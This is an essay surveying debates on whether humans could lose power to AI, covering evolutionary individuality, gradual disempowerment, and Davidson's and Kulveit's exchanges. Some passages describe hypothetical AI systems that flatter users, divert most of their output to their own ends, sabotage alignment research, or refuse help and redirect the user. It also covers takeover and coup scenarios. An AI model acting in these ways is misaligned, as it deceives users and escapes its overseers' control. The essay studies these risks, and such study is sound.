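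The objection is weaker for a person paired with an AI assistant, because the person does reproduce. In that case, the view's weak point is whether the child inherits the assistant's particular traits.

### The mitochondrion comparison

If selection came to act on humans and AI together, Rainey would expect people to lose autonomy, because the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. He suggests people could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy. Complex cells began as an association between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus.

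Rainey argues that having created AI does not ensure that humans would remain the controlling part of a combination with it. Selection would favour whatever arrangement made the combination reproduce most successfully, regardless of which part came first. Control could go to the part best able to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information.

This is a sound reply to the view that makers automatically remain in charge, but it does not show that AI would end up in control. Rainey notes that at the start AI would depend fully on people, while people could still manage without it.

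Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that the comparison is also limited because the complex cell came from two lineages that already reproduced independently, whereas AI is a human construction, like agriculture or language. The cell's history is therefore little guide to how something that people build and copy would acquire reproductive interests of its own.

The expected loss of autonomy also depends on a transition taking place. The ecologist Yohay Carmel predicted that societies would control their members more tightly as they became more like evolutionary individuals. Nejad Kourki counters with work by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, who describe early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that were complex without strong control from the top. People can depend on one another, or on machines, without losing as much freedom as a cell does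 in a body.

Humans and AI that evolved as one unit would not necessarily think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration between humans and AI. At one level, which is already common, AI organises or retrieves information while people keep their own goals and judge the results. At the highest level, people and AI would maintain and revise a shared set of memories and thoughts, but Shi says nobody has established this. A human–AI individual could therefore have functions shaped by natural selection, such as making more copies of itself, without representing any goals.

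Hochberg does not think a loss of autonomy would necessarily be threatening. In a statement published by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he points out that earlier transitions produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But he and Rainey also want people to guide their evolution with AI in order to keep their agency, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Complexity and stability are properties of the whole. A more stable whole could still be a loss for people because, unlike mitochondria, they have plans for their lives that it could frustrate.

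### Partners and parasites

AI could affect human evolution without becoming part of a new individual. Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, considers this possibility in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024). In an article on PsyPost, he compares the growing variety of AI applications to the microbes, plants and animals that share an ecosystem. These applications could alter people's physical, biological and social surroundings, and so change which inherited traits help people have children. According to Neuroscience News, the traits he discusses include brain size, attention span and personality, though he thinks cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones in the near term.

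This kind of selection could also work against the technological system by reducing its influence on people. Suppose some people had fewer children because they spent so much time with AI companions. If an inherited trait made them more likely to spend time this way, the trait would become rarer, and later generations would contain more people who resisted such companions. Any genetic effect would take many generations.

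In *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), Brooks and the philosopher Rachael Brown argue that people's relationship with their smartphones can change from mutualistic to parasitic. Biologists call a close relationship between species mutualistic if both benefit, and parasitic if one benefits at the other's expense. Phones help people find their way and keep in touch, but many apps also hold users' attention and collect their data for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers. Brown and Brooks consider the relationship parasitic when it benefits these businesses at the user's expense.

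Brown and Brooks compare this with cleaner fish on coral reefs, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by biting their hosts. The larger fish can chase a cheat away or stop visiting it. Such a relationship stays useful to both sides if the host can notice exploitation and respond to it. Phone users may find both difficult, because much of what an app does is hidden from them and they need the same phone for banking, work and travel. Brown and Brooks therefore think that individual restraint is not enough and that governments may have to limit addictive features and data collection.

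The criterion is more useful than a general complaint about dependence, since a person can depend on a map app and still benefit from it. It also lets us judge two apps on the same phone differently. But the comparison with biology is loose. Biologists usually measure a parasite's harm by its effect on the host's survival and reproduction, while a phone may disrupt its owner's sleep or concentration without affecting how many children they have. Someone still has to decide which of the user's interests count and how to weigh them against the phone's benefits.

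Habits can spread without people and machines reproducing together. Through the cultural selection that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a practice such as letting software assign tasks can pass between rival firms that aren't descended from one another. Workers who follow the assignments keep their jobs, and others learn to expect the same arrangement.

Nejad Kourki doubts that selection between whole groups explains much of human culture. He cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's point that people learn from many others rather than copying one cultural parent. Imitation and deliberate choice may therefore matter more in culture than selection does. Either way, people could come to suit the software, much as in Rainey's business example, without a new evolutionary individual forming.

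## The view that people lose influence once they are no longer needed

Rainey's human–AI individual would still need people, because they would supply its bodies and its means of reproduction. Kulveit and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which economies, states and cultures can manage without people. They published the argument in January 2025, and a conference version, *Position* (2025), followed in July. They call the outcome gradual disempowerment and think it could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. Their reasoning has six steps:

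1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
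5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough from what people want, people become disempowered, perhaps permanently, and may be unable to secure even basic needs.

The second step is the most original part of the argument. Dependence on people is harder to see than votes or purchases because nobody has ever lived without it. For example, a government that ignored an election result would still need officials, soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate.

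### Economies and states that can do without people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that people both decide what the economy produces and do much of the producing. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and because she earns money from work of her own. If AI replaced most workers, wages would no longer provide most of that money. Firms would then have less reason to make what households want, unless people had income from investments or the government. (Whether owning AI would protect people is a separate dispute, covered in the next section.)

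Earlier machines also replaced workers, who mostly found other work. Calculators took over arithmetic, for instance, but people still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become able to make such decisions too, which would leave displaced workers without more complex tasks to move into.

People who hold this view think competition would push firms to hand over decisions to AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, describes a scenario in which a financial firm makes more money because its AI traders beat human ones, and its rivals copy it. Years later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price falls because the systems had the better strategy. Because the first firms to delegate gain power by doing so, their success is not evidence against the argument. Sharma and colleagues similarly expect people to compete with teams of humans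 and AI before they compete with AI acting alone.

Expectations could speed this up. If students and employers think that AI will soon master a skill, they have less reason to learn or teach it, and fewer people will be able to do the work without AI. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to private life, arguing that once AI reliably makes better choices, people can still decide for themselves but will get worse results if they do.

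States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. He cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its population in the eighteenth century. Armies of ordinary men with muskets had become more effective than knights backed by poorly armed peasants, and they required educated recruits. Duvenaud thinks the process could reverse if machines did the fighting and the work.

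History supports the weaker claim that rulers have a reason to keep the people they need alive and productive. Being needed brings people rights mainly when they can also strike, leave or refuse to fight. Duvenaud's own phrase, "life can only get so bad when you're needed", fits this weaker claim better, because it describes a limit on bad treatment. Slave-owning societies depended heavily on enslaved people and used violence to make them work. Prussia taught its peasants to read long before it let them vote as equals, and until 1918 its electoral system gave more weight to those who paid more tax.

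States also look after people whose work they do not need. Rich countries pay pensions to citizens who will never work again, although pensioners can vote and have relatives who work. Oil states are a closer comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing most people. In Saudi Arabia, Duvenaud says, the ruling family's many members live well on undemanding jobs but have little political freedom. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and shares the wealth through a democratic government, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. But even oil states need human soldiers, police and officials, so they do not show how long good treatment would last in a state that needed nobody.

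Kulveit and colleagues particularly emphasise the security forces. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that loses their loyalty may fall. Automated forces would remove this check. The legal forms of democracy might still survive. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep formal authority after losing any practical ability to challenge decisions or change the objectives that AI systems pursue.

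### Culture without human hosts

The argument covers people's values as part of culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs, practices, art and media. In their account, cultural variants compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to remember them, act on them and teach them to others. Variants such as recipes, currency and ways of settling disputes often helped the communities that adopted them. A variant that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm it could do.

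Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition did much to wipe them out, so their fate shows a peaceful community losing to violent ones rather than people being saved from a harmful idea. The limit favours whatever helps a community survive, including a readiness to fight, and protects people's welfare only indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the limit was always imperfect. It can also work very slowly, as with the Shakers, a celibate Christian group that has lasted more than two centuries by taking in converts and orphans.

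According to Duvenaud, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, the limit was weakening before AI. Rich societies can survive bad ideas that would have destroyed poor societies, and a shared global culture leaves fewer separate communities to compete.

AI could weaken people's influence over culture much further, because it can do things that only people could do before. The printing press spread ideas faster, but people still wrote the books and read them. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI could displace people. It can produce songs, stories and essays, choose which of them reach an audience, and replace the people someone would otherwise talk to. The third affects values most directly, because people often work out what they think is right by arguing with friends, parents or teachers.

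People would have good reasons to let this happen. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companions can easily supply unlimited patience and affection, which most people cannot get from other humans. AI can also tailor entertainment to one person at low cost. As more people use such systems, anyone who declines may find it harder to take part in social life.

When only people pass on culture, a cultural variant has to appeal to people or at least be hard for them to resist. If AI systems also create, select and transmit culture, variants could succeed because AI systems find them easy to process and reproduce, or because they bring AI systems more resources. Human creators might increasingly make work for AI audiences, much as they now adapt videos to suit recommendation algorithms. This could happen without any AI system wanting a different culture, because the change would come from selection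 among variants.

Duvenaud expects any future beings to communicate, see and remember, because these abilities help them compete. Things people value that give no such advantage, such as children's laughter, family farms and particular human languages, might vanish unless people protect them. He also expects the pressure on human values to be strongest while people still have votes and vetoes, because changing their minds is then a way to gain power.

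Duvenaud thinks people may come to campaign for resources for AI systems out of affection. He sees an early sign of this in August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire an AI model called GPT-4o. Many users had become attached to it, and the company kept it available after they protested. Duvenaud does not count this as disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, he discusses why aligning AI with humanity may become unpopular.

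Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney" as a variant that machines reproduce easily. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included these texts. With a few lines of prompting, a user could get Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, to behave like Sydney. Sahoo goes further, saying that the AI training loop, not people, propagated the character.

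The evidence does not support Sahoo's description. People prompted Sydney to appear, publicised it and decided what to put in the training data, and companies now usually modify their products to suppress it. Language models can also imitate Sherlock Holmes, another character people have written about extensively. Sydney shows that a pattern from one AI system can reach others through published text. To show that selection favours patterns suited to machines, researchers would need evidence that these patterns spread better than others that people liked equally well.

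AI could also generate and test new variants of stories and ideas far faster than people can, which would matter even if human taste still decided which ones succeeded. Testing thousands of versions of a story may turn up one that exploits a weakness in its readers. Kulveit and colleagues expect more persuasive conspiracy theories and more extreme moral doctrines, and they worry about losing practices that took centuries to develop and that keep rival groups at peace. Societies learn to resist such things, as many people have learned to ignore spam, but this takes years, and newer variants would arrive in the meantime.

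These effects would weaken the old limit without removing it. AI systems still rely on people to make chips and run power stations, so a variant that wrecked human society would destroy its AI hosts along with its human ones. The limit would disappear only if machines could maintain themselves. The worst cultural outcomes could therefore happen only if the economic part of the argument is also right.

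In a milder outcome, human culture thrives but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media have spread their knowledge and strengthened ties between tribes. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Similarly, people might make more and better art than ever while AI systems produce most culture and mediate the rest.

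The comparison shows that a culture can be lively and still have little influence. It is less useful for judging whether influence would decline gradually, because Indigenous peoples lost theirs largely through conquest, the seizure of land and schooling meant to erase their cultures. Sahoo treats Indigenous cultures as a present case rather than an analogy, arguing that AI systems trained mainly on English-language and Western material already disadvantage Indigenous languages and oral traditions, though he gives no measurements.

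### How losses in one domain worsen the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may not restrain firms, and public opinion may not restrain governments, because each of these systems can influence the others for any purpose. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape law and public attitudes to smoking. Firms that profit from replacing workers with AI could do the same, and become richer and more influential as they succeeded.

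Even well-meant measures to protect people could shift the problem from one area to another. If a government taxed AI profits to pay every citizen an income, the payments would replace their wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Duvenaud expects many of them to campaign full-time for a larger share, since they would have no other way to get richer. Governments might find the unrest intolerable and restrict protest. Giving voters more direct power would leave the state more exposed to whatever had shaped public opinion.

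Sahoo thinks the spiral begins in culture, since people use their values to decide how to vote and what to regulate. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each system faces its own pressure to adopt AI, so losses could begin in any of them. Their examples show that one failure can spread, but not how often it would. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, despite the industry's money.

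### The reflexivity problem

People usually know when they have lost a job, and may notice when their votes stop mattering. Sahoo argues that a loss of influence over culture is harder to recognise because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. He calls this the reflexivity problem. For example, AI companions might gradually teach people to prefer friends who never disagree with them. People might then think highly of their AI companions and find human friends rude. If Sahoo is right, people cannot rely on complaints, boycotts or elections to warn them of such a loss.

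This raises the worry that no evidence could count against the view. Sahoo's definition of "memetic capture" strengthens that worry. Capture occurs when AI progressively displaces people from making, selecting, passing on and contesting culture, when culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and when people can no longer recognise the displacement. By this definition, contented people may have been captured, and anyone who recognises the displacement has not been captured yet. Ellul dealt with satisfied workers in much the same way.

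But researchers could measure the displacement without asking anyone how they feel about it. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture, which in simplified notation is

*C* = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*.

*P* is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made works, so if AI-made works took up 40% of attention, *P* would be 0.6. *S* is the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans meaningfully oversee, and *R* is the share of social time that people spend with other people. *D* compares the diversity of AI-made culture with that of human culture. The weights *w* add up to 1. If the index held steady for decades while AI became much more capable, that would be strong evidence against Sahoo's account.

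A fall in the index would be harder to interpret, because the index records how much people do, not whether the result is good for them. Someone who talks to people for three hours a day and to AI for one has an *R* of 0.75, but so does someone who talks to people for fifteen minutes and to AI for five. A society would get a perfect score on *P* even if its citizens were writing propaganda, as long as they wrote all of it themselves. Sahoo also wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights. He wants the assemblies to act before companies release new kinds of system, partly because the reflexivity problem would affect the index as well if their members' values had already changed.

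Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer. They accept that culture largely determines what people want, but argue that researchers can still study how it affects human welfare. A practice could make people lonelier or shorten their lives even if they liked it. Someone would still have to decide how much loneliness matters compared with, say, convenience. The claim that people have lost something can therefore be refuted, but only if its defenders state a standard in advance and do not revise it when people turn out to be happy.

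Sahoo also overstates how hard it is to notice cultural change. Duvenaud notes that people may regret the time they spend on clickbait even as they keep watching it. The members of a society also don't all change together, so older people and outsiders can often see what others have stopped noticing. The speed that Kulveit and colleagues fear would make change easier to notice, since many people still remember what came before a change that takes ten years, though they might be unable to stop it.

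### Resistance and formal models

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument leaves out organised opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but none that slows it, and that their society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. He expects people to form movements, demand laws and sometimes reject AI because they resent the pressure to accept it. They may also act on predictions before these come true, as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause upheaval before AI could take control.

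This objection is fair to the original paper, which lists possible countermeasures but does not work out how opposition would change events. It is less fair to Duvenaud's later account, in which governments take away freedoms because of mass protest. The two accounts differ mainly over timing. Protesters are in a strong position while strikes can still stop production and soldiers can still change sides, but in a much weaker one after automation has removed both possibilities. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle, but not to expect people to win it.

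Duvenaud himself expects some gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or a faster takeover that people are by then too weak to prevent, rather than a purely gradual loss. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. That is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

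Formal work has covered only parts of the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one version as a flowchart, in which capable AI displaces human workers until people cannot afford to survive, but does not estimate how likely each step is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Sahoo proves some results about his proposed rules, for example that a type of AI system does no cultural harm while regulators keep it off the market. These results follow from the rules and do not model how culture changes.

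Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model of wages in which the share of tasks only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, a period of rising pay would not show that workers were safe. But the model assumes full automation, which many critics dispute, and it does not include politics or culture.

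Researchers disagree most directly about how competition between states affects people's welfare. MacInnes and colleagues argued in 2024 that military and economic rivalry strongly affects how well states treat their people, and that a technology can leave people worse off by making unequal states more competitive. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organise, another researcher presented a game-theoretic model with only two powers. According to Duvenaud, the model has a stable outcome in which both keep spending heavily on their citizens' welfare.

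## The view that people who own and use AI will keep control

Some critics accept that AI could do almost all the work but doubt that humanity would lose control. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, argues that in the economy, culture and the state, some people would keep their power as long as AI did what they wanted. He concludes that the convincing stories of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on power concentration, in which a few people gain control over everyone else. He thinks gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at those two dangers, but not an important danger of its own.

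Davidson accepts that most people could lose a great deal of influence, and doubts only that everyone would.

### Income without wages

Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people would stop earning wages if AI did all the work. But when a machine replaces a worker, the money that paid the worker still goes to somebody, normally the machine's owner. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income would then come from capital, such as factories, computer chips and shares in firms. People own this capital, so as a group they would still receive all the income.

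They would receive most of it even if AI systems did earn wages. Suppose that people own all the capital, and that the government taxes AI wages and hands the revenue to people. The human share of income is then

*h* = 1 − *a*(1 − *t*),

where *a* is the share of all income that AI systems earn as wages and *t* is the tax rate. If AI systems earned 40% of all income and paid half of it in tax, people would still receive 80%.

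Davidson also expects AI wages to be low. A firm with enough chips can run another copy of an AI worker, so copies would compete for work until each earned little more than the rent on its chips. The copies could save almost nothing, and the rent would go to the people who own the chips. An opponent objected that companies compete too, yet some earn more than their costs, invest the difference and build up lasting advantages. Davidson concedes that AI wages might not fall all the way to running costs, but expects them to come close.

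He also doesn't see why competition would make owners give up their property. Someone who lets AI run a business unchecked may beat a rival who insists on long meetings, and can still collect the profit. In 80,000 Hours' scenario of a financial firm that hands its trading to AI, the shareholders get richer.

This is a good answer to the claim that humans would lose their influence just because they stopped earning wages, but it offers little to people who own nothing. The richest 10% of US households hold close to 90% of the shares that households own, according to Federal Reserve data. Davidson says his argument points strongly towards concentrated economic power.

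The paper questions whether ownership would be secure, since property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson replies that this is already true, and asks why it would matter more in future. The answer he received was that someone who loses her savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on. Without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and would rely on the state to protect what they owned even though it no longer needed their work.

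People also have to own the right assets. In a fast-changing economy, new firms may create most of the new wealth before ordinary savers can buy into them. At the time of this exchange, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant pointed out that such rules would exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people. This would leave the advantage with the few people legally allowed to invest, which would be another case of power concentration.

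Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give every citizen an investment and forbid them to spend more than the investment earned. Citizens would then have an income that did not depend on new redistribution each year, but they would still need the state to protect the investment.

### What buyers choose and whom people copy

Davidson accepts that AI may make most of what people read and watch. But he argues that as long as people have most of the money, producers will have to offer things that people choose. He grants that AI removes the old limit on ideas that ruin the communities holding them. But he says AI systems that promoted human extinction would still have to persuade people who have a strong instinct to stay alive and plenty of money to spend on other things.

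Davidson also expects people to learn by imitation. Some will fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, as he thinks some already do with TikTok. They will visibly do badly and lose status and economic influence. Others will do well because they choose things that help them flourish, and the next generation will copy them. Davidson doesn't claim this argument is conclusive.

The history of smoking partly supports him. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12% in 2022, and people with more education quit faster. But cigarettes had been fashionable for decades before researchers established the harm, which had to happen before smoking declined. Imitation protects people only if they can see the harm and the harm lowers the standing of those who suffer it. If a society came to admire people who left every decision to AI, imitation would spread the habit.

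Kulveit replies that Davidson treats people's tastes as given. He thinks culture largely forms buyers' preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He adds that being rich doesn't protect people from this influence, and gives the example of a group of anonymous political accounts on X, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, which he says influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answers that ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, and that people would own the AI systems that produce culture.

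Owning those systems would not give people control over their own tastes. The owners of a clickbait company can tell its software what to do, but they compete with other companies for attention and may not care how its output affects readers. Davidson's argument from demand works best for harms that buyers can recognise, such as a product that makes them ill. It is weakest for value drift, because a product that changes what people care about also changes what they will pay for next.

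### Advice from trustworthy AI

Even if most people lost their influence, some would still run governments and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how these leaders could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. He expects a few countries and companies to dominate, so perhaps dozens of people would need to agree. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so they could reward cooperation and punish cheating. At worst, he suggests, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

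They could also ask AI for advice. Duvenaud credits AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that AI systems aligned to a person or organisation would eventually start working on this problem for them. He calls this an obvious objection that the original paper did not directly address.

Critics in an online discussion of the paper suggested that company directors could ask an AI system what would happen before changing how the company is run. If it predicted that no human would have any power left, they would choose a different arrangement. Self-interest would be enough, since shareholders, board members and officials all have selfish reasons to keep their own power. If a few organisations left humans without power anyway, everyone else could use the courts against them.

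Kulveit thinks this view overestimates how free leaders are. A prime minister or chief executive gets status and some power, but in return mostly serves the institution's interests, often without noticing. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution too. In his example, an AI system honestly tells a user that only a massive reform of the government would prevent disempowerment. It then declines to help because destabilising the government would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead, so the user still can't do much about the problem.

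People may also understand a warning and ignore it. One of the paper's authors imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI do as it likes afterwards. If enough leaders made such deals, others might have to do the same to keep up.

A supporter of the paper described the pressure as a contest between two teams, each made up of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its humans stay in charge. The supporter expects that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be team A, and its humans will no longer be in control.

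A critic replied that team B's condition need not put it at much of a disadvantage, because its AI can do everything that team A's AI does and still let people decide how to use the winnings. AI researchers call this "strategy stealing". The critic added that keeping people alive would be cheap, estimating that feeding everyone on Earth would cost about 1% of world output. Another participant objected that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would cost far more.

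The result changes if team B first has to make its AI trustworthy. In the critic's example, team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and whichever team is ahead takes everything. Team B would normally win half the time. Suppose it spends a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead and the work succeeds, so its chance is

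(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6.

The critic blames this loss on unsolved alignment rather than gradual disempowerment, and expects team B to suffer it only once. A continuing loss would be much worse. If keeping people in charge reduced team B's relative power by 1% every week, team B would lose half of that power in about 69 weeks. Nobody has measured whether the actual loss would be closer to a one-time loss or a continuing one.

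Duvenaud adds that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Suppose several local governments are in an arms race, and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might race to make binding commitments before their rivals could. Governments with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated deal, fearing that they would later lose their power because of it. Duvenaud isn't certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

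Duvenaud compares people to monkeys whose valuable forest lies next to a human city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives, but other humans and organisations pursue only their own growth and become richer. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and they go broke paying rent. Davidson, answering a similar comparison, points out that no part of the human economy exists to provide goods for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would provide them for people. Duvenaud's monkeys also never owned the city. His comparison therefore fits best if many AI systems end up working for organisations that people no longer control, which Davidson doubts will happen.

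### How kings lost power

Both sides appeal to the history of European monarchy. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud asks how kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in the rates and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the money is raised or spent. Similarly, AI-run institutions might keep collecting income for people who have no real say in how it is used.

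A critic objected that kings did not lose power smoothly and subtly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, James II lost his throne in 1688, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the equivalent would be a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

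Each side is right about part of the history. Force settled whether an English king could rule without Parliament, but much of the later decline in royal power was peaceful. No monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834, and in 1760 George III exchanged the income from the Crown's lands for a fixed annual payment. Kings kept their titles throughout, which supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can outlast real power. But the power they lost went to other people, first members of Parliament and later voters. The example therefore doesn't show how all humans could lose power at once, unless institutions can hold power independently of the people in them.

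Ideas also played a part. The same critic noted that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, because few writers on their own side were as witty. Some came to believe they should have less power. AI might persuade people to give up power in a similar way, but witty writing would no longer be scarce. The critic thought that even if groups on the side of humans produced only 1% of AI-made content, their content could be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it. This assumes that people will keep preferring what serves their own interests, which Kulveit disputes.

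Duvenaud's other example is the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly did not share in the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Even so, the historian W. D. Rubinstein estimated in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. Cheap grain from North America then reduced the rents farmers could pay. Owners can clearly fall behind when their kind of property loses value, but the aristocrats fell behind other people, who owned the factories and railways.

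### Davidson's strongest version of the opposing case

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even after researchers solve the technical problem of alignment. He guesses, without using a model, that they are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that people could deal with gradual problems as they arise, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good.

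He then tries to make the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several competing groups of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AI systems do not try to seize power, but they are somewhat misaligned and use part of what they produce for their own purposes. People who rely heavily on them still get ahead of people who don't.

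Success then changes what these people believe. They come to think that an AI system's aims are as good as anyone's, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter, because such beliefs justify what they are already doing. They prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling AI that tells users uncomfortable truths. More cautious people invest their money and keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority. In the end, an owner's AI systems divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own ends, and she receives the rest.

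Leaders might not stop this, because it would not kill them or make them poor. Agreements would also be hard to check. One country's AI could verify another country's AI only by inspecting its code and training data, and the other country would refuse for fear of spying.

Davidson finds this story coherent but unlikely. Radical cultural change often happens because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One of the paper's authors replied that older people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of AIs researched the problem. He expects these AIs either to be aligned enough to make steady progress or to sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

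He also tries to make the argument without assuming that AI is misaligned. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but not sell it, because it embarrasses them and customers prefer flattery. A minority who wanted the truth could protect their own wealth but would be outvoted on what humanity does with the rest. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't think the risk was large. In both versions, people stay rich enough to act but stop wanting to, so the argument depends much more on value drift than on lost wages.

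### What each side means by "aligned"

Kulveit thinks alignment needs a clearer definition. He considers it common to call an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He believes all humans could lose power even if AI met this standard. He would agree that disempowerment requires misalignment if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after full and informed reflection.

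Davidson rejects Kulveit's conclusion even on the weaker definition, so they disagree about more than words. If AI could resolve conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

An obedient AI system can still carry out a reckless order. A supporter of the paper imagines a system that offers to build a more powerful successor, but warns that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The user agrees for fear of losing to a rival. If people took seven such gambles, each independent of the others, the chance that all turned out well would be about 48%.

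The outcome also depends on whom the AI is aligned to. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI serves the state in general, officials will end up approving decisions they no longer make. If it serves the president personally, the result in his view is a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee losing control and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit would point to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states protect people partly because they need them.

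Both sides accept that AI could leave most people with little influence, and that misaligned AI would make this more likely. They disagree about whether the people who still own companies and hold office would keep control. Davidson expects at least some of them to be able to redirect the AI systems that work for them and still stay competitive. The paper questions whether institutions and rivals would allow this, and whether people whose values had changed would still want to try.

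## The view that new values or rule by AI need not be a loss

Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, though most of his argument is about how people could keep control. Other writers care less about keeping control. They accept that humans may lose influence, or that later generations may want very different things, but deny that either must be a loss.

### Barnett on the decline of the aristocracy

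When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, Matthew Barnett asked in a comment whether peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing. Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, compared humanity with the aristocracy. Duvenaud treats the aristocrats' loss of influence as a warning, but Barnett pointed out that few people now regret it. One reason is that growth can enrich everybody, so aristocrats did not have to become poorer for others to become richer. The other is that aristocrats were never the only people who mattered, and most other people gained.

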